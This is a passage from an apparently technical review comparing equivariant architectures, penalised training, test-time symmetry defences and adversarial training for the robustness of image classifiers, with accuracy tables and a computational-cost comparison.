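Without rotated training images, the G-CNN gained only about seven points over the ordinary network. Its symmetry covers quarter turns, and the attacker can't turn the image by more than 30°. Two architectures designed for other angles didn't solve the problem either. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues tried a Spatial Transformer, which predicts how an image has moved and undoes the movement, and an Equivariant Transformer, which generalises the polar redrawing of Esteves and colleagues. Trained without rotations, the Spatial Transformer reached 36.68% against the grid and the Equivariant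 Transformer reached 13.15%, which is below the ordinary network. With rotations, they reached 79.28% and 84.21%. All the specialised networks still needed rotation augmentation, which they were designed to replace.

The G-CNN did make better use of the rotated images. With the same augmentation on CIFAR-10, it was 13 points more accurate than the ordinary network against the grid attack and 3 points more accurate on clean images. Some of this difference may come from its 12 extra layers.

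Yang and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks match or outperform the equivariant ones. This is clearly true on SVHN, where the penalised networks are more accurate on both clean and transformed images. On CIFAR-10, the network with the random penalty matches the G-CNN against the grid but is five points less accurate on clean images. With the worst-of-ten penalty, the ordinary network is five points more accurate than the G-CNN against the grid but nearly three points less accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues also chose λ using test-set accuracy against the grid, which somewhat favours the penalised networks.

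The experiment compares an ordinary network trained with the penalty to a G-CNN trained without it. The table has no row for a G-CNN trained with the penalty, so the experiment can't rule out that the combination would work best. Yang and colleagues name this combination as future work.

They also prove that this kind of robustness involves no trade-off with ordinary performance under three assumptions: the label never depends on which version of an image appears, data are unlimited, and the network can represent every invariant function. A classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss then also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. Small rotations of a house number fit the first assumption, and clean accuracy on SVHN rose under the penalty. It fell on CIFAR-10, so the theorem is only a rough guide when data are limited. Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task to show that no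 such theorem can hold in general for pixel changes.

### Using symmetry when the network classifies

Voting leaves the weights alone and uses symmetry only when the network classifies. Two further defences apply the same idea to pixel attacks.

*Symmetry Subgroup Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* bases its defence on the fact that an ordinary network often labels an image and its mirror image differently. This inconsistency is undesirable on clean images but can help on attacked ones, because a perturbation designed for the original image may stop working once the defender flips the image. The defence needs no adversarial examples and no change to the architecture.

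An attacker who knows about the flip can flip the image first. To counter this, the paper adds an artificial symmetry, inversion, which replaces every pixel value v with 1 − v. Inversion and a self-reversing symmetry such as a mirror flip generate the Klein four-group, whose members are doing nothing, flipping, inverting, and doing both. Each member undoes itself. If the attacker inverts the image before perturbing it, the defender still gets the same four versions in a different order, so the attacker gains nothing by transforming first.

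*Symmetry Subgroup Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* does consider an adaptive attacker with perfect knowledge, and reports leads of up to 50% over PGD adversarial training on ImageNet. Closure under the four transformations doesn't restrict the perturbation itself, though. An attacker can also search for one δ that fools the network on all four versions at once, by raising

Σ_h L( f(h(x + δ)), y )

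where h runs over the group. A convincing test has to include this attack. Designers' own adaptive attacks have often proved too weak, so a lead this large over adversarial training needs confirmation from somebody else.

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* makes the network's behaviour more equivariant on attacked images, at the moment of classification. A correction of this kind can use the equivariance error

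E(x) = ‖F(gx) − ρ(g)F(x)‖²

where F(x) stands for the features. If an attack has made E unusually large, the defender can adjust the input slightly to bring it down and then classify the result. The paper cites Kamath and colleagues for the finding that training for equivariance lowers adversarial robustness, and presents correction at test time as a way around the problem. That finding came from training on rotated images, so it needn't apply to symmetry in the weights. An adaptive attack on such a defence has to find a perturbation that survives the correction, which usually means differentiating through all of the correction's steps.

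Neither approach can help a network that already has the symmetry. If f is exactly invariant to a flip g, then f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), so the flipped image gets the same wrong label. If the features are exactly equivariant, E is zero for both clean and attacked images, so there is nothing to correct. These defences rely on a mismatch between an ordinary network and the symmetry of its images, so any success they have is not evidence that building the symmetry into the architecture improves robustness.

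### Adversarial training of an equivariant network

Wang and colleagues call their architecture complementary to defences that change the training data. That would be a good reason to use the architecture even if adversarial training is stronger, but their results cover only three of the four cases needed to test the claim. The table shows accuracy under PGD at 0.05.

| | Clean training | Adversarial training |
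|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.14% | 42.1% |
| Equivariant network | 37.80% | not reported |

The missing figure should be well above 42.1% if symmetry and adversarial training correct different weaknesses, and close to 42.1% if they correct the same one. If the 37.80% is mostly due to a weak attack, adversarial training should barely change the equivariant network's PGD score but greatly improve its score under a stronger attack.

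Combining adversarial training with an invariant architecture can reduce computation. A network exactly invariant to quarter turns is equally robust on an image and its three rotated copies. Rotating the worst perturbation of the upright image gives the worst perturbation of the rotated one, and both lead to the same weight update. Adversarial training on the upright image therefore also covers the three copies, whereas an ordinary network would have to be attacked and trained on all four separately. This saves up to three quarters of the computation when the rotated copies matter, as they do for galaxies or microscope slides, but a saving isn't guaranteed for photographs that are always upright.

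Built-in symmetry might also reduce the conflict between robustness to rotations and robustness to adversarial perturbations. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, adding rotated images to adversarial training lowered VGG16's accuracy under PGD by 12 points, and their curriculum recovered only part of the loss. An invariant architecture handles quarter turns without any change to the training images, so it could avoid some of this loss, but it would still have to learn the angles in between from the data.

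MeanSparse, a recent entry on RobustBench, is a reason for caution about architectural additions to adversarially trained networks. It takes the leaderboard's top network after training and adds an operator that makes its features sparser around their mean. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the new operator lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse doesn't involve rotation, but an adversarially trained p4 network would need the same kind of check before a gain of one or two points could be treated as evidence of greater robustness.

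### What each method costs

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe equivariance as competitive with adversarial training "at fraction of computational cost". They give no figures, but counting multiplications is a rough way to check whether the claim is plausible.

In the earlier example of a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, a p4 layer with the same number of weights needs four times as many multiplications as the ordinary layer. A p4 layer with the same number of feature maps needs about as many multiplications as the ordinary layer. If the p4 layer keeps 64 filters, each in four orientations, both the input and the output grow to 256 maps, and it needs 16 times as many. Adversarial training does not change the layer but repeats the gradient calculation. The table sets the ordinary network with clean training to 1.

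| Method | Training | Classifying an image |
|---|---|---|
| p4, same number of feature maps | 1 | 1 |
| p4, same number of weights | 4 | 4 |
| p4, same number of filters | 16 | 16 |
| Adversarial training, one step | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, seven steps | 8 | 1 |
| Worst-of-ten rotations and shifts | about 6 | 1 |

Engstrom and colleagues estimated the worst-of-ten figure. Their method uses ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training uses one of each. Actual running times also depend on memory and on how well the software uses the hardware. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, equivariant networks with matched width took 9% longer per epoch than the ordinary network, which is consistent with the first row.

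Without parameter counts for Wang and colleagues' networks, any of the first three rows could apply. In the first, their claim is right. In the second, the equivariant network needs half the computation of seven-step adversarial training but twice that of the one-step method, which Pan and Yao found almost as effective. In the third, it needs twice the computation of seven-step training.

The last column also matters, because a wider network needs more computation to classify each image, while adversarial training adds none. Suppose that training takes 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and that a backward pass takes as long as a forward one. Compared with seven-step adversarial training, training a p4 network with the same number of weights then saves the equivalent of 40 million forward passes through the ordinary network. The p4 network needs the equivalent of three extra forward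 passes for each image it classifies, which cancels the saving after about 13 million images.
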